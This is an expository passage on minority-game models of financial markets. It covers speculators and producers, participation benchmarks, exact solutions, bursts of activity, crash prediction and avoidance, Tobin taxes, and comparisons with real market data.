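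Challet and colleagues concluded that speculators, the agents who may abstain, need someone else to win from. They added producers, who always act and have only one strategy each. A producer might be a company that buys foreign currency to pay its suppliers. It can accept a small loss on the exchange because it makes its profit elsewhere.

Suppose that after a certain item of news, producers who want to buy outnumber those who want to sell by 10. One speculator who sells reduces the margin to 9 and gains 9 points. If n speculators sell, each gains 10 − n, so their total gain is n(10 − n). Five speculators would share 25 points, nine would share 9, and ten would get nothing. The profit comes from the producers' predictable behaviour, and competition among speculators removes it.

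Producers also benefit from this competition. If their strategies are random and there are no speculators, each producer loses an average of one point a round, because its own choice adds to the margin against it. With enough speculators to remove the pattern, producers lose nothing on average. De Martino and Marsili compare the relationship to symbiosis in *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents*. In *Modeling Market Mechanism with Minority Game*, however, Challet and colleagues found that speculators who had to act every round and each held two opposite strategies made an average profit only if there were more than about 1.87 producers for every possible item of news. With 256 possible items, that is about 480 producers.

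### The effect of joining

A strategy's record is misleading even if the strategy keeps doing as well as before, because agents scoring a strategy they are not using ignore how using it would have changed the outcome. De Martino and Marsili show that a strategy earns about one point less per round when used than its record suggests, because the agent using it adds one to the margin on the side it chooses.

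One point a round is a lot compared with what most strategies can earn. The average gain of a random strategy, as measured by an outside observer, follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance H/P, where H is predictability and P is the number of possible items of news. Without producers, H/P is at most about 0.1, which gives a standard deviation of 0.32. A strategy must then be more than three standard deviations above average to earn anything when used, and only about one in 1,300 is. With enough producers to raise H/P to 1, about one in six strategies would earn something when used.

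Challet and colleagues calculated that when H/P is 0.1, an agent would need more than 750 strategies to profit if it always used the best one, and about 2,400 if it followed the scores in the usual way. But with as few as nine, it would already seem to be making a profit, judging by its scores. They could not check these figures by simulation because the populations required were too large for their computers.

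*"Illusion of control" in Minority and Parrondo Games* (2007) reports a related result for agents who must always act. On average, agents who kept switching to their best-scoring strategy earned less than their strategies had scored, and they would have done better by switching at random.

Agents can avoid some losses by allowing for their own effect on the outcome. Suppose again that buyers outnumber sellers among producers by ten, and nine speculators are selling. Buyers then outnumber sellers by a margin of one, so each of the nine gains a point a round. Fifty other speculators are watching, and each credits its own selling strategy with a point a round. Their scores rise together until all fifty join, sellers outnumber buyers by 49, and everyone who sold loses 49 points. If the watchers had allowed for their own effect, each would have seen that joining would reduce the margin to zero,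 leaving no reason to join. The nine could then have continued to profit.

Simulations that include both producers and abstaining give a similar result. Challet, Marsili and Zhang, in *Stylized facts of financial markets and market crashes in Minority Games*, found that once speculators allow even approximately for their own effect on the market, each ends up either always using one strategy or never playing. The largest swings and the sharp transition described below both disappear.

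An agent's own effect on the outcome matters over many rounds because it always counts against the agent. The margin between the two sides favours sometimes one and sometimes the other, so it largely cancels out over time. Economists often justify ignoring the agent's effect on the grounds that one trader in a large market is negligible, which is true in a single round because the margin is usually much larger than one. Agents who learn only which side won cannot calculate what would have happened if they had chosen differently, but De Martino and Marsili suggest that they could give a small bonus to the strategy they are using. In the crowded phase of the ordinary minority game, even a tiny bonus substantially reduces volatility.

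### A benchmark that keeps rising

In 2001, Challet and colleagues addressed unearned gains with a benchmark, ε, rather than by giving their speculators this foresight. The benchmark is the rate at which a strategy's score must grow for its holder to keep acting, so the agent compares the score with a steadily rising level instead of with zero. In their formula, this level is εt/P after t rounds, so it rises by ε every P rounds. Later versions raise it by ε every round.

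Suppose the level rises by 0.1 a round. An agent joins when its only strategy is one point above the level and leaves when it is one point below. Its earnings depend on how long it stays:

| Rounds in the game | Rise in the level | Agent's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20 | 2 | 0 |
| 50 | 5 | +3 |

An agent that joins in briefly still loses, but it can stay for long only if it earns points at nearly the required rate, ε. Challet and colleagues divide ε into two parts, an allowance for unearned gains and the interest the agent could earn by keeping its money elsewhere. They therefore argue that ε should be positive even if the interest rate is zero.

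When the benchmark ε is positive, speculators keep trading only if there are producers. Galla, Mosetti and Zhang explain in *Anomalous fluctuations in Minority Games and related multi-agent models of financial markets* that speculators lose on average without producers, so they all eventually stop trading. Challet, Marsili and Zhang also found no activity without producers when ε was positive. As they added producers, the number of active speculators rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of producers. When ε was zero or negative, speculators kept playing even without producers.

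### A model with an exact solution

Challet and Marsili solved a simple version of this game in *Criticality and finite size effects in a simple realistic model* (2003). In each round all agents see the same signal, which is chosen at random from P possibilities and replaces the history of past results. Every agent has one strategy, a random list that gives +1 (buy) or −1 (sell) for each signal. The N_p producers always follow their strategies, while each of the N_s speculators either follows its strategy or abstains.

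In this model A is the number of buyers minus the number of sellers, not attendance. A speculator whose strategy recommends the action a updates its score by

U(t+1) = U(t) − a·A(t) − ε.

If buyers outnumber sellers by 10 and ε is 0.1, a strategy that recommended selling gains 9.9 points and one that recommended buying loses 10.1. The probability that the speculator acts is

1 / (1 + e^(−ΓU)),

where Γ is a positive number that sets how strictly agents follow their scores. With Γ = 1, a speculator acts 88 percent of the time when its score is 2 and 12 percent of the time when it is −2. If Γ is infinite, it acts whenever its score is positive. (The 2003 preprint omits the minus sign in the exponent, which would make agents less likely to act as their scores rose. De Martino and Marsili print it correctly.)

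Let φ_i be the fraction of rounds in which speculator i acts once the game has settled down. There are three possibilities. If its score grows on average, it ends up acting in every round, so φ_i = 1. If its score falls on average, it stops acting, so φ_i = 0. It can go on acting in only some rounds if its score neither grows nor falls in the long run. These are also the conditions for the minimum of

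H_ε = H + 2ε Σφ_i,

where H is the average over all signals of the squared mean of A, and the sum covers all speculators. Speculators don't try to minimise this function, but their separate decisions have that effect. When ε is zero, they make the outcome as unpredictable as they can. A positive ε adds a cost for each active speculator, and a negative ε adds a reward.

A case with only one possible signal shows why the sign of ε matters so much. Producers again have ten more buyers than sellers, and there are 100 speculators, of whom 50 have a strategy that recommends selling and 50 have one that recommends buying. Minimising H_ε gives these average numbers of active speculators:

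| Benchmark | Active sellers | Active buyers | Total active |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| ε just above 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| ε just below 0 | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| ε = −1 | 50 | 41 | 91 |

Ten sellers are enough to cancel the producers' pattern. When ε is slightly positive, nobody else has a reason to act. When it is slightly negative, even a speculator who only breaks even has a reason to act, so additional buyers and sellers join and cancel one another out. With 1,000 speculators instead of 100, 10 would still be active when ε is just above zero, but 990 would be active when it is just below.

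When ε is exactly zero, any total from 10 to 90 is possible as long as active sellers outnumber active buyers by ten, and the starting scores determine which total occurs. *Spherical grand-canonical minority games with and without score discounting* (2008) reports a similar dependence on the past in a mathematically simpler variant. If the number of speculators slowly falls below the transition and then rises again, the game need not return to its earlier state.

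### How many speculators take part

With many signals, a speculator's strategy opposes the producers' pattern after some signals and adds to it after others, so it takes more speculators to cancel the pattern. The number of active speculators jumps at ε = 0 only if there are enough speculators in total. Challet and Marsili divide the numbers of speculators and producers by the number of signals, P, to get n_s = N_s/P and n_p = N_p/P. In an infinitely large population with n_p = 1, the jump first appears at n_s = 4.15. Below this value, the number of active speculators changes smoothly as ε passes through zero.

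Bianconi, Galla and Marsili, in *Effects of Tobin Taxes in Minority Game markets*, print the equations of the exact solution. Solving them confirms the value of 4.15 for n_p = 1, and gives about 5.2 if there are twice as many producers. They also show how many speculators are active on average. The table gives the numbers for every 100 signals and 100 producers:

| Speculators available | Active when ε = 0.1 | Active when ε = −0.1 |
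|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 | 38 |
| 500 | 72 | about 320 |
| 2,000 | 48 | about 1,740 |
| 20,000 | 34 | about 19,400 |

With a positive benchmark, the number of active speculators rises and then falls as the pool grows, after which it hardly depends on how many are waiting. Challet and Marsili describe it as converging to a constant, but by the equations it keeps falling, so slowly that a tenfold increase in speculators reduces it only from 48 to 34. The market becomes very selective because a larger pool contains more strategies that happen to oppose the producers' pattern closely, so fewer active speculators are needed to remove it. With a negative benchmark, nearly everyone in a large pool takes part even though there is almost nothing to win.

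A good record is a poor guide to whether there is room for another participant. When someone joins a large pool with a positive benchmark, better-placed speculators have probably already taken the available gains. Some predictability remains because speculators stop before they have removed all of it. When n_s is above 4.15, the predictability H is proportional to the square of the benchmark ε, so halving the benchmark cuts predictability to a quarter.

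Volatility also depends on the benchmark, ε. With 2,000 speculators and ε = 0.1, volatility in the solution is about 15 percent of what the producers would cause on their own. Challet and Marsili found that when ε is negative, volatility reaches a minimum and then rises as more speculators join.

### Large swings in finite populations

In the exact solution for an infinitely large population, A follows a normal distribution whenever ε is not zero. Simulations with smaller populations produced fat tails, with very large imbalances much more common than in a normal distribution. Challet and Marsili found that the probability of an imbalance larger than x fell roughly as x^(−β). With ε = 0.01 and n_p = 1, the exponent β was about 2.8 at n_s = 20 and 1.4 at n_s = 200. Imbalances larger than 2x were therefore about 7 times rarer than those larger than x in the first case, and 2.6 times rarer in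 the second. In a normal distribution, imbalances larger than four standard deviations are about 700 times rarer than those larger than two.

The benchmark ε also affects the tails, which become thinner as it moves away from zero. De Martino and Marsili report that at n_s = 100, the tail exponent β rises from 1.4 to 2.3 and then 3.1 as ε increases from 0.01 to 0.1 and then 0.5.

It is less clear how much of the difference between 2.8 and 1.4 comes from adding speculators. Challet and Marsili held the product of P and N_s at 16,000, so the simulation with n_s = 20 had about 570 speculators and 28 signals, while the one with n_s = 200 had about 1,800 speculators and 9 signals. According to their explanation of the swings, having fewer signals also makes large swings more likely.

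That explanation starts from the fact that all speculators update their scores using the same A. In a very large population, each score depends mainly on how well its own strategy does on average, so speculators join and leave almost independently and their choices largely average out. In a smaller one, a single large imbalance can move many scores in related ways, and many speculators then join or leave together. This produces further large imbalances, which move the scores again. The swings can sustain themselves only if these shared shocks are strong compared with the steady growth or decline of individual scores. Challet and Marsili estimate that they begin when

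(√(H/P) + ε)² × P/σ² ≈ 1.11/√P,

where σ² is volatility and the constant 1.11 comes from fitting simulations with ε = 0.1. The left side measures the steady part and the right side the shared shocks. Swings occur when the left side is smaller. They also disappear if Γ is small, because agents then respond gradually to changes in their scores.

Close to the transition, the left side is proportional to ε². The largest ε that allows these swings is therefore proportional to P^(−1/4), or to N^(−1/4) if the population grows in proportion to the number of signals. A population 16 times as large then has a window half as wide. At n_s = 20, the condition gives a window edge of ε = 0.1 for about 850 speculators and about 0.017 for a million.

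At any fixed positive benchmark, adding enough agents therefore removes the fat tails. But the window shrinks slowly as agents are added, so even a large population can have fat tails if its benchmark is small. Physicists disagree about whether real markets meet these conditions. Very small benchmarks are also harder to study because, as Bianconi and colleagues note, the time the game takes to settle down grows in proportion to 1/ε. If a simulation is too short, a temporary disturbance could look permanent.

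Being inside the window doesn't guarantee large swings either. In *Stylized facts in minority games with memory*, Challet, Marsili and De Martino ran the same game 50 times for each set of conditions, and only some of the runs near the transition had fat tails. They suspected this was because agents never forget, so they let old results gradually lose weight. The starting scores then no longer mattered. The swings were small and normally distributed at first, but large ones appeared long after the agents had forgotten the early rounds.

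The exact solution does not cover agents who forget, because their settled state no longer corresponds to the minimum of a single function such as H_ε. In *Minority games with finite score memory*, Challet, De Martino and colleagues add that no such agent settles permanently into always acting or never acting, and that none of the available mathematical methods explains the behaviour satisfactorily. This limits how far the results apply to the participation thresholds that Johnson and others had studied, because the agents in those studies count only recent rounds.

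### When benchmarks differ

The exact solution gives every speculator the same benchmark, but real people differ in how much they must expect to gain before they take part. *On the transition to efficiency in Minority Games* (Galla and De Martino, 2007) gives a fraction q of speculators a benchmark of exactly zero and the others positive or negative ones. The outcome still becomes completely unpredictable once there are enough speculators, as long as q is above zero. Otherwise, some predictability always remains.

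This is because very little is left to gain near the transition, so speculators with a positive benchmark stop acting and those with a negative benchmark act every time. Only speculators with a benchmark of zero can still adjust how often they act, so they alone must remove the remaining pattern. If the others all have a benchmark of 1, the equations imply that the zero-benchmark group must reach 4.15 speculators per signal. When that group is half of all speculators, the transition therefore moves from n_s = 4.15 to 8.3.

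Speculators with negative benchmarks make the task harder, since they behave like additional producers. In one of the cases that Galla and De Martino studied, the speculators whose benchmarks are not zero divide equally between 0.25 and −0.25. If 80 percent have a benchmark of zero, the transition comes at n_s of about 6.0. It moves further away as that share falls. (The paper says at one point that the unpredictable phase shrinks as q increases, but its equations give the opposite result.)

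The same happens in a version of the bar problem where people tolerate different levels of crowding. Galla and De Martino found that mean attendance could equal the average preferred level only if a definite share of people preferred exactly that level. When preferences were spread evenly over a range, attendance could come close but did not match it.

If benchmarks were spread smoothly across the population, almost no agents would have a benchmark of exactly zero, so the sharp transition probably depends on the assumption that many agents are identical. The benchmark has also proved useful in other models, such as Chan and Galla's 2026 game. In that game, speculators become more inclined to play only while their expected payoff is above ε, and the producers' fixed choices give each speculator a constant incentive to play or stay out.

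## Why does activity come in bursts, and can the bursts be foreseen or damped?

When agents can abstain, busy rounds tend to cluster together, as do quiet ones. Financial markets show a similar pattern, which economists call volatility clustering. Cristelli, Pietronero and Zaccaria (2011), in *Critical Overview of Agent-Based Models for Economics*, describe how large price changes tend to follow large ones, although the direction of the next change remains unpredictable. These clusters have no typical length and can last for days or years.

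The spikes at short memory arise because many agents share a few strategies. In *On a universal mechanism for long ranged volatility correlations*, Bouchaud, Giardina and Mézard proposed that long bursts can arise without shared strategies, from how each agent decides when to start and stop acting.

### Waiting for a score to cross zero

Suppose an agent has one strategy and acts only while that strategy's score is above zero, the score of doing nothing. In the unpredictable phase of the game, no strategy wins on average, so the score moves like a random walk. The agent can switch between acting and abstaining only when the score returns to zero.

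The time between visits to zero varies enormously. Suppose the score rises or falls by one point each round with equal probability. For an even number of rounds s, there are exactly as many paths that never return to zero as there are paths that end at zero. The chance that a spell lasts longer than s rounds is therefore

C(s, s/2) / 2^s ≈ √(2/(πs)) ≈ 0.80/√s,

where C(s, s/2) counts the ways to choose which half of the steps go up.

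| Rounds s | Chance that a spell lasts longer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 100 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% |

The probability that a spell lasts about s rounds falls as s^(−3/2), so slowly that the average length is infinite. Half of all spells end after two rounds, but the rare long ones account for most of the rounds.

In practice something limits the longest spells. Suppose that none lasts more than s₀ rounds. Adding up the chances of surviving each round gives an average length of about 1.6√s₀. At a randomly chosen moment, the chance that the current spell will end within the next τ rounds is the same sum over τ rounds, 1.6√τ, divided by this average. That equals √(τ/s₀). Once the spell ends, the score is equally likely to go either way, so the agent's earlier state says nothing more about what it will do. The correlation between an agent's activity now and τ rounds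 later is therefore about

1 − √(τ/s₀).

With s₀ = 10,000, the correlation between an agent's earlier and later states is 0.99 after one round, 0.90 after 100 and 0.50 after 2,500. If the correlation fell by the same proportion each round and was also 0.90 after 100 rounds, it would be 0.07 after 2,500. An agent that follows its score can therefore switch rapidly for a while and then stay active or inactive for a very long time.

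Bouchaud and colleagues extend this to the whole population by considering two extremes, in which agents all switch independently or all switch together. In both cases, total activity has the same pattern of correlation over time as a single agent's, but the bursts differ greatly in size. If 501 agents are each active half the time, the standard deviation of the total is about 11 when they switch independently and about 250 when they switch together. The random walk explains how long bursts last, but their size depends on how many scores cross zero at once. In small populations near the transition, shared shocks can make many scores cross together.

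Spells do not grow without limit because a strategy that does well attracts users, who spoil it, and because agents may forget old results. If scores count only the last T rounds, as with most participation thresholds, an agent's earlier activity should be only weakly correlated with what it does more than T rounds later. If nothing limited the spells, the correlation between earlier and later activity would keep changing the longer the game ran.

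Giardina, Bouchaud and Mézard, in *Microscopic Models for Long Ranged Volatility Correlations*, tested the argument on a minority game in which agents could abstain. Each of the 501 agents had two strategies, and there were 0.51 histories per agent, which corresponds to a memory of about eight results. When this ratio was above about 1, all the agents eventually stopped playing. For all five agents they examined, the share of spells longer than s fell as 1/√s up to a cut-off that was similar for each. When agents never forgot, the cut-off grew in proportion to the population.

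Giardina and colleagues also measured the mean squared change in the number of active agents between rounds τ apart. It grew as √τ before levelling off, and the whole curve was fitted well by V(1 − e^(−√(τ/τ₀))), where V is the level at which the curve flattens and τ₀ sets how quickly it gets there. Only the initial √τ growth follows from the random-walk argument, which applies only to agents whose scores have no steady drift.

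### A market that traders can leave

*Bubbles, crashes and intermittency in agent based market models*, by Giardina and Bouchaud, adds cash, shares and interest to the minority game. Agents can hold either a stock or a bond that pays interest. Each agent has a few active strategies, drawn at random, and an inactive one. An active strategy specifies whether to buy or sell after each possible sequence of recent price changes. A change counts as a rise only if it exceeds the interest rate.

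Each round represents about a week and proceeds as follows:

1. Every agent follows its highest-scoring strategy. A buyer offers a small fraction g of its cash, and a seller offers the same fraction of its shares.
2. The price changes by Q/λ, where Q is the excess of buy orders over sell orders as a share of all stock, and λ measures how hard it is to move the price.
3. Buyers and sellers trade as far as their orders match, and the rest of the orders lapse.
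4. Active strategies gain or lose points according to how the price moves after the trade, less the interest rate. The inactive strategy's score stays at zero.

With the parameters used, old scores fade over about a hundred weeks. Agents also sometimes ignore their strategies, selling if the stock has long outperformed the interest rate and buying if it has underperformed. They do this more often as the gap widens.

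Under this scoring rule, unlike the minority game's, a buyer profits if others push the price up afterwards, so being in the majority can be profitable. The price impact of trading, g/λ, and the polarisation of the strategies determine which kind of market results. Polarisation is positive if the strategies tend to follow trends and negative if they tend to bet against them.

| Regime | Price impact | Strategies | Price |
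|---|---|---|---|
| Bubbles and crashes | below about 0.4 | unbiased or trend-following | long rises, then sudden falls |
| Intermittent | above about 0.4 | close to unbiased | quiet periods and violent ones |
| Stable | either | sufficiently contrarian | small movements around a steady trend |

A small bias is enough to produce the stable regime. At high price impact, the change comes at a polarisation of about −0.03, where 48.5 percent of strategies recommend buying after an unbroken run of rises, compared with 50 percent without bias.

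A bubble starts when the price happens to rise for several weeks. If agents have two active strategies each, three-quarters of them hold at least one that recommends buying after a run of rises. They buy, the price rises further, and those strategies gain points. The remaining agents have only strategies that recommend selling, which lose points until the agents drop out, and the loss of these would-be sellers helps the bubble grow. Almost no one is selling at first, so hardly any shares change hands, but the price still rises because it depends on orders, not completed trades.

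As the price rises, the buyers' cash buys fewer shares and its growth slows towards the interest rate. The buying strategies then barely beat doing nothing. A few sales by agents who think the stock has risen too far can produce a single fall, which changes the recent history. About half of the active agents now hold strategies under which they sell. These sellers have accumulated a lot of stock and the remaining buyers can afford little of it, so the price collapses. Without the agents who sell because the stock has outperformed, the bubble would never end.

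In the intermittent regime, bubbles start by chance, about once every 2^(m+1) weeks when agents remember m price changes, or once every 64 weeks for m = 5. Volatility is unusually low after a crash, because strategies that recommended selling have built up such a lead that agents keep using them whatever happens next. Each agent then always responds the same way to a given history of price changes, so the market repeats a cycle.

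In simulations with 10,000 agents and a price impact of 0.75, the number of active agents followed the same curve over time as in the minority game. Giardina and Bouchaud could not produce long-lasting volatility clustering when every strategy was active, and they call the inactive option a crucial ingredient. But they also describe other models in which clustering arises because volatility depends on how far the price is from its fundamental value, or because traders plan over different periods. In their own model, activity and volatility were almost unrelated when activity was near its average, and strongly related only when activity was far above average.

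Giardina and Bouchaud suggest why real markets might be in the intermittent regime. People invest more when trends are steady and predictable, which raises g, while unfilled orders encourage changes that make the market more liquid, which lowers λ. Both effects raise the price impact until the trends disappear and the risk puts people off investing more. This is plausible, but the simulations used values of g and λ fixed in advance. Cristelli and colleagues argue that a good model should reach the realistic regime on its own, and that modellers often neglect this requirement.

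### Forecasting without knowing the agents

The strategy scores behind the bursts may make individual large changes predictable, though the length of the bursts does not. A strategy's score depends only on past results, so anyone who knows the rules can calculate it without knowing which agents hold the strategy. In *Predictability of large future changes in a competitive evolving population*, Lamper and colleagues used this fact to forecast a game from the outside.

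Researchers generated a series from a minority game with abstention, in which 101 agents had a memory of three rounds. They then treated the game's settings as unknown and tested candidate combinations. For each combination, they fed the series through a copy of the game and worked out which strategies would have cleared the threshold in each round. They forecast that the difference between the numbers of agents choosing the two options would be proportional to the difference between the numbers of qualifying strategies recommending them. The forecast was more uncertain when more strategies qualified. Over 200 rounds, the correct combination produced the forecasts that correlated most strongly with the actual series.

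To look further ahead, Lamper and colleagues followed every possible sequence of winning options and weighted each by its probability. A four-round forecast has eight sequences, because the last result does not need to be fed back into the scores. Most forecasts were too uncertain to be useful, but some predicted a large movement within a narrow range. They called these periods "predictable corridors" and checked that the forecasts in them were as reliable as the rest. Over 1,000 rounds not used for fitting, the squared errors of the one-round forecasts were typically about 40 percent of those from assuming no change.

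In a separate test, they fitted the settings on 3,000 rounds and examined the twenty largest movements in the next 2,000. About half fell in narrow corridors, so both their size and direction were predictable. For the rest, the method usually predicted the direction correctly but not the size.

The forecaster needed to know almost everything about how the agents made decisions except who held which strategies. All the agents had the same memory, scoring window and threshold, which never changed, and the true settings were among the candidates the forecaster considered. The forecaster also took no part in the game. If the agents had acted on its forecasts, they would have faced the same problem as Arthur's bar-goers with a shared prediction.

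### How a crash builds up

In *Anatomy of extreme events in a complex adaptive system*, Jefferies and colleagues explain where this predictability comes from. They define a crash loosely, as an obvious trend over a fairly short period, and treat rallies the same way. They give each history a weight equal to the number of times in the last T rounds that a fall followed it, minus the number of times a rise did. These weights determine the scores of all strategies.

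For example, suppose agents remember three price movements and score their strategies over the last 60 rounds. In those rounds, the price has risen after three consecutive falls eight more times than it has fallen. Sellers win when the price rises, because buyers are then in the majority. Strategies that recommend selling after three falls have therefore gained a net eight points from this history, and those that recommend buying have lost eight. Within each group, the points from the other seven histories average to zero, so the groups' average scores are +8 and −8.

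If the participation threshold is a net score of 4, most of the qualifying strategies now recommend selling after three falls. The next time the price falls three times in a row, most active agents sell and it falls again. The last three movements are still all falls, so the same strategies keep recommending selling. They lose a point each time because they are in the majority. The crash can last for about eight rounds, until their average score reaches zero, if old results leaving the window do not change the count. If all the selling strategies had the same score, they would drop below the threshold together after about four rounds. When scores are more spread out, agents leave gradually and the decline is smoother.

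Only two histories, three falls and three rises, can repeat themselves in this way. Other crashes pass through a cycle of histories, such as one with four falls for every rise. Crashes can also recur because agents forget old results. As first the results that caused the crash and then the crash itself leave the scoring window, the weights swing back and forth and can return to their dangerous values. Another crash occurs only if the game then reaches the critical history again.

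In *Managing catastrophic changes in a collective*, Lamper and colleagues found that the cause of a large change in their version of the bar problem built up in the scores over many rounds, and that no single coin toss immediately caused one. Both they and Jefferies and colleagues suggest that a manager could monitor the weights and, when one became large, keep the game away from that history until the weight had fallen. To monitor the weights, the manager would need to know the past results and the lengths of the agents' memory and scoring window, but not which agents hold which strategies. The manager would also need some way to change the outcome of a round. Neither paper tests this proposal.

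### Steering around one crash

Hart and colleagues asked in 2002 whether a small push could prevent a crash. Hart, Lamper and Johnson published a fuller version the following month, *An Investigation of Crash Avoidance in a Complex System*. They again studied a single crash, chosen at random, in a game where 101 agents each had two strategies and a memory of three. From 33 rounds before the crash, the only uncertainty came from coin tosses that settled ties. They calculated all 949 paths the game could take over 56 rounds, and the probability of each.

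Only one path was possible for the first 12 rounds. The paths then separated, but most crashed between rounds 33 and 50. Their price changes were very similar when the crash began but differed widely by its end. Someone able to calculate all the paths could therefore have foreseen the crash and estimated when it would end.

Hart and colleagues divided the paths into those that finished above the average price and those that finished below it. By round 33, the price had risen 0, 2 or 4 more times than it had fallen, and paths with fewer net rises were more likely to finish above average. This fits the explanation of how crashes build up, because early falls use up some of the points that selling strategies have gained. They compared this to immunisation, where a small reaction now prevents a larger one later. They suggested that a manager could cause a small fall in a round when the two sides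 were almost equal, perhaps by controlling a single agent.

Hart and colleagues did not simulate such a manager or change anything in the game. Their comparison is still stronger than one between different games, because all the paths started from the same position and differed only in their coin tosses. Fixing the result of a toss would put the game on one of the paths already calculated. But a path could finish above average and still include the crash, and they do not report how many paths avoided it or how much smaller it was on the better ones. They say the crash was typical, but one example cannot show how often the method would work. *Managing catastrophic changes in a collective* therefore goes too far in citing this work as showing that such systems "can actually be 'vaccinated'".

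The calculation also needs far more information than the forecasts did, because it uses every agent's strategies, all the current scores and the recent results. Without the agents' strategies, a manager could still estimate which way the price was likely to move, but would not know exactly when one extra agent could change the result.

### A tax on taking part

A tax is a cruder way to dampen the swings, but it requires less detailed knowledge. In 1972 the economist James Tobin proposed taxing all currency transactions at 0.05 to 0.5 percent to discourage speculation. Bianconi and colleagues studied such a tax in 2006 using the game with producers and speculators. Unlike an entry fee at the bar, which only people who go would pay, this tax applies to both buying and selling, so agents can avoid it only by abstaining.

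For speculators, a tax of τ per trade (τ no longer stands for a time lag) has the same effect as raising the benchmark from ε to ε + τ. Producers pay the tax too, but they trade regardless. The effect on volatility depends on how close the market is to the transition at ε = 0. With one speculator and one producer for each possible signal, there were too few speculators for a transition, and a small tax made little difference. With 20 or 60 speculators per signal, simulated markets had large swings at low benchmarks, and a high enough tax reduced those swings considerably.

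The tax moves the market away from the transition, so it removes only the extra volatility that appears there in finite populations. In an infinitely large market, the exact equations show that the tax increases volatility. With 20 speculators per signal and one producer, raising ε + τ from 0.1 to 1 increases volatility from about 15 percent to 35 percent of what producers would cause alone. Predictability rises about seventyfold because fewer speculators remain to cancel the producers' pattern. This is why Bianconi and colleagues warn against setting the tax too high, and why it helps small markets more than large ones.

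A tax large enough to reduce volatility may be unrealistically high. In simulations with 60 speculators per signal and ε = 0.01, volatility fell substantially only when the tax τ was more than ten times ε, which represents the speculators' profit margin on a trade. Small taxes also take a long time to work, because the market settles slowly when ε + τ is small.

That delay matters more when the population keeps changing. Bianconi and colleagues ran simulations in which new speculators, with new strategies, slowly replaced old ones at random. If ε + τ was very small, the agents never had time to adjust to one another, and volatility stayed high however large the market was. A moderate tax reduced volatility by helping the market settle before its membership changed too much. This is a stronger argument for a tax than the fixed-population results, because the extra volatility in a fixed population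 disappears as the market grows.

The paper is inconsistent about who would pay more of the tax. It says that speculators contribute much more than producers in the simulations with 60 speculators per signal, but its conclusion says that producers contribute more in both examples. The exact solution supports the second claim. With ε + τ = 0.1 and a large pool of speculators, there are fewer than half as many active speculators as producers, so producers would pay at least two-thirds of the tax. Speculators could pay a larger share in a small market during a burst of activity.

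Galla and colleagues raise a general objection to models that explain large price changes by changes in trading volume. They point out that the effect of an order on the price may also vary with the number of traders. If a tax drives traders away, each remaining order could move the price further. Bianconi and colleagues report similar results when they link liquidity to the number of active traders.

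Giardina and Bouchaud also added transaction costs to their market model. High costs can prevent a bubble from starting by making the first purchases unprofitable, and they cause other bubbles to collapse sooner. In the intermittent regime, costs reduce the number of active agents and make the market more stable, but activity still comes in long bursts. Giardina and Bouchaud estimated that costs would have to reach a few percent per trade to have much effect in a realistic market, while a tax of about 0.01 percent would probably change little. Tobin's highest rate, 0.5 percent, is well below their estimate.

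## Do these models describe real markets?

The proposals for taxing or steering these games matter to a regulator only if real markets work in a similar way. When physicists read the games as markets, the two options become buying and selling, abstaining becomes staying out of the market, and the number of active agents becomes the trading volume. The price then depends on A, the number of buyers minus the number of sellers. Galla and colleagues give the usual rule,

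log p(t+1) = log p(t) + A(t)/λ,

where p is the price and λ is the market's liquidity, which measures how hard it is to move the price. If λ is 10,000, an excess of 100 buyers raises the price by about 1 percent. This proportional change in price is called the return.

The minority rule represents competition to buy low and sell high. Jefferies and colleagues reasoned in 2000 that when most agents want to buy, they push the price up, so the few sellers get a good price and the buyers overpay.

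### Regularities in market data

Economists call statistical patterns that recur across markets "stylised facts". Physicists have mostly tried to reproduce three of them: fat tails (an excess of very large price changes), the clustered volatility described earlier, and persistent volume (busy trading periods tend to follow busy ones, and quiet periods tend to follow quiet ones).

In the data Galla and colleagues show for the S&P 500 index of American shares, returns larger than 2x are about eight times rarer than returns larger than x. They also report that the correlation between the sizes of price changes fades very slowly. With a typical exponent of 0.2, making the time between changes a hundred times longer reduces the correlation to 40 percent of its previous value.

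The basic minority game produces neither fat tails nor clustered volatility. Its returns follow a normal distribution or one with several separate peaks. Galla and colleagues conclude that trading volume has to vary for these patterns to appear, either because agents can abstain or because their capital grows and shrinks with their success. When agents can abstain, games with a finite number of agents produce both patterns near the critical point. But the match with real data depends on the settings. The simulations described earlier gave tail exponents from 1.4 to 3.1, compared with about 3 for the S&P 500.

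Jefferies and colleagues obtained all three regularities from a more elaborate model, in which 101 agents tried to buy low and sell high and 50 followed trends. Agents could abstain, and wealthier or more confident ones traded more. A market maker, a dealer who fills unmatched orders, adjusted the price to keep its stock of shares near zero. When the researchers replaced the market maker with an auction that matched supply and demand exactly in every round, prices swung excessively and tended to reverse. The realistic results therefore depended on the pricing rule as well as the agents, and abstaining was only one of several features that could have contributed.

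Reproducing three regularities is also a modest goal. *International Financial Markets Through 150 Years* (2025) lists eleven and notes that no known stochastic model reproduces all of them, although one reproduces ten.

### Predicting real prices

A game can have realistic statistics and still be useless for forecasting, because its crashes need not happen when real ones do. To test whether a game can forecast, researchers replace its own history with that of a real market. The agents see whether the market price rose or fell in each of the last few periods, and their combined choice is the forecast of the next move.

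Jefferies and colleagues ran these models on hourly dollar-yen exchange rates from 1990 to 1999. The agents predicted the direction of the next change correctly about 54 percent of the time. The researchers compared this result with runs on random histories and could reject chance as the explanation. This is plausible, since ten years of hourly trading gives roughly 60,000 predictions.

They ignored trading costs and acknowledged that this made the trading scheme unrealistic. If gains and losses are equally large, a trader who is right 54 percent of the time earns 8 percent of the average price change per trade. If the average hourly change is 0.1 percent, that profit is 0.008 percent of the amount traded, so a cost of 0.01 percent per trade would turn it into a loss.

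The hourly data also contained a simple pattern in which rises and falls tended to alternate. Jefferies and colleagues write that their agents predicted much better than a simple method that estimates the probability of a rise after each history, but they give no figures. They also don't report the number of agents, the memory length or the number of strategies, so nobody can repeat the test exactly.

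Wiesinger, Sornette and Satinover (2010), in *Reverse Engineering Financial Markets with Majority and Minority Games using Genetic Algorithms*, fitted games to daily values of the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index. For each day, a search procedure looked for the sets of strategies that made a game's output best match the index over a recent period, such as 25 days. The researchers then used the ten best fits to predict whether the index would rise or fall the next day. They tested five kinds of game, all of which let agents abstain. Majority games reward agents for choosing the more popular option, and the delayed versions score a choice by the price change one step later.

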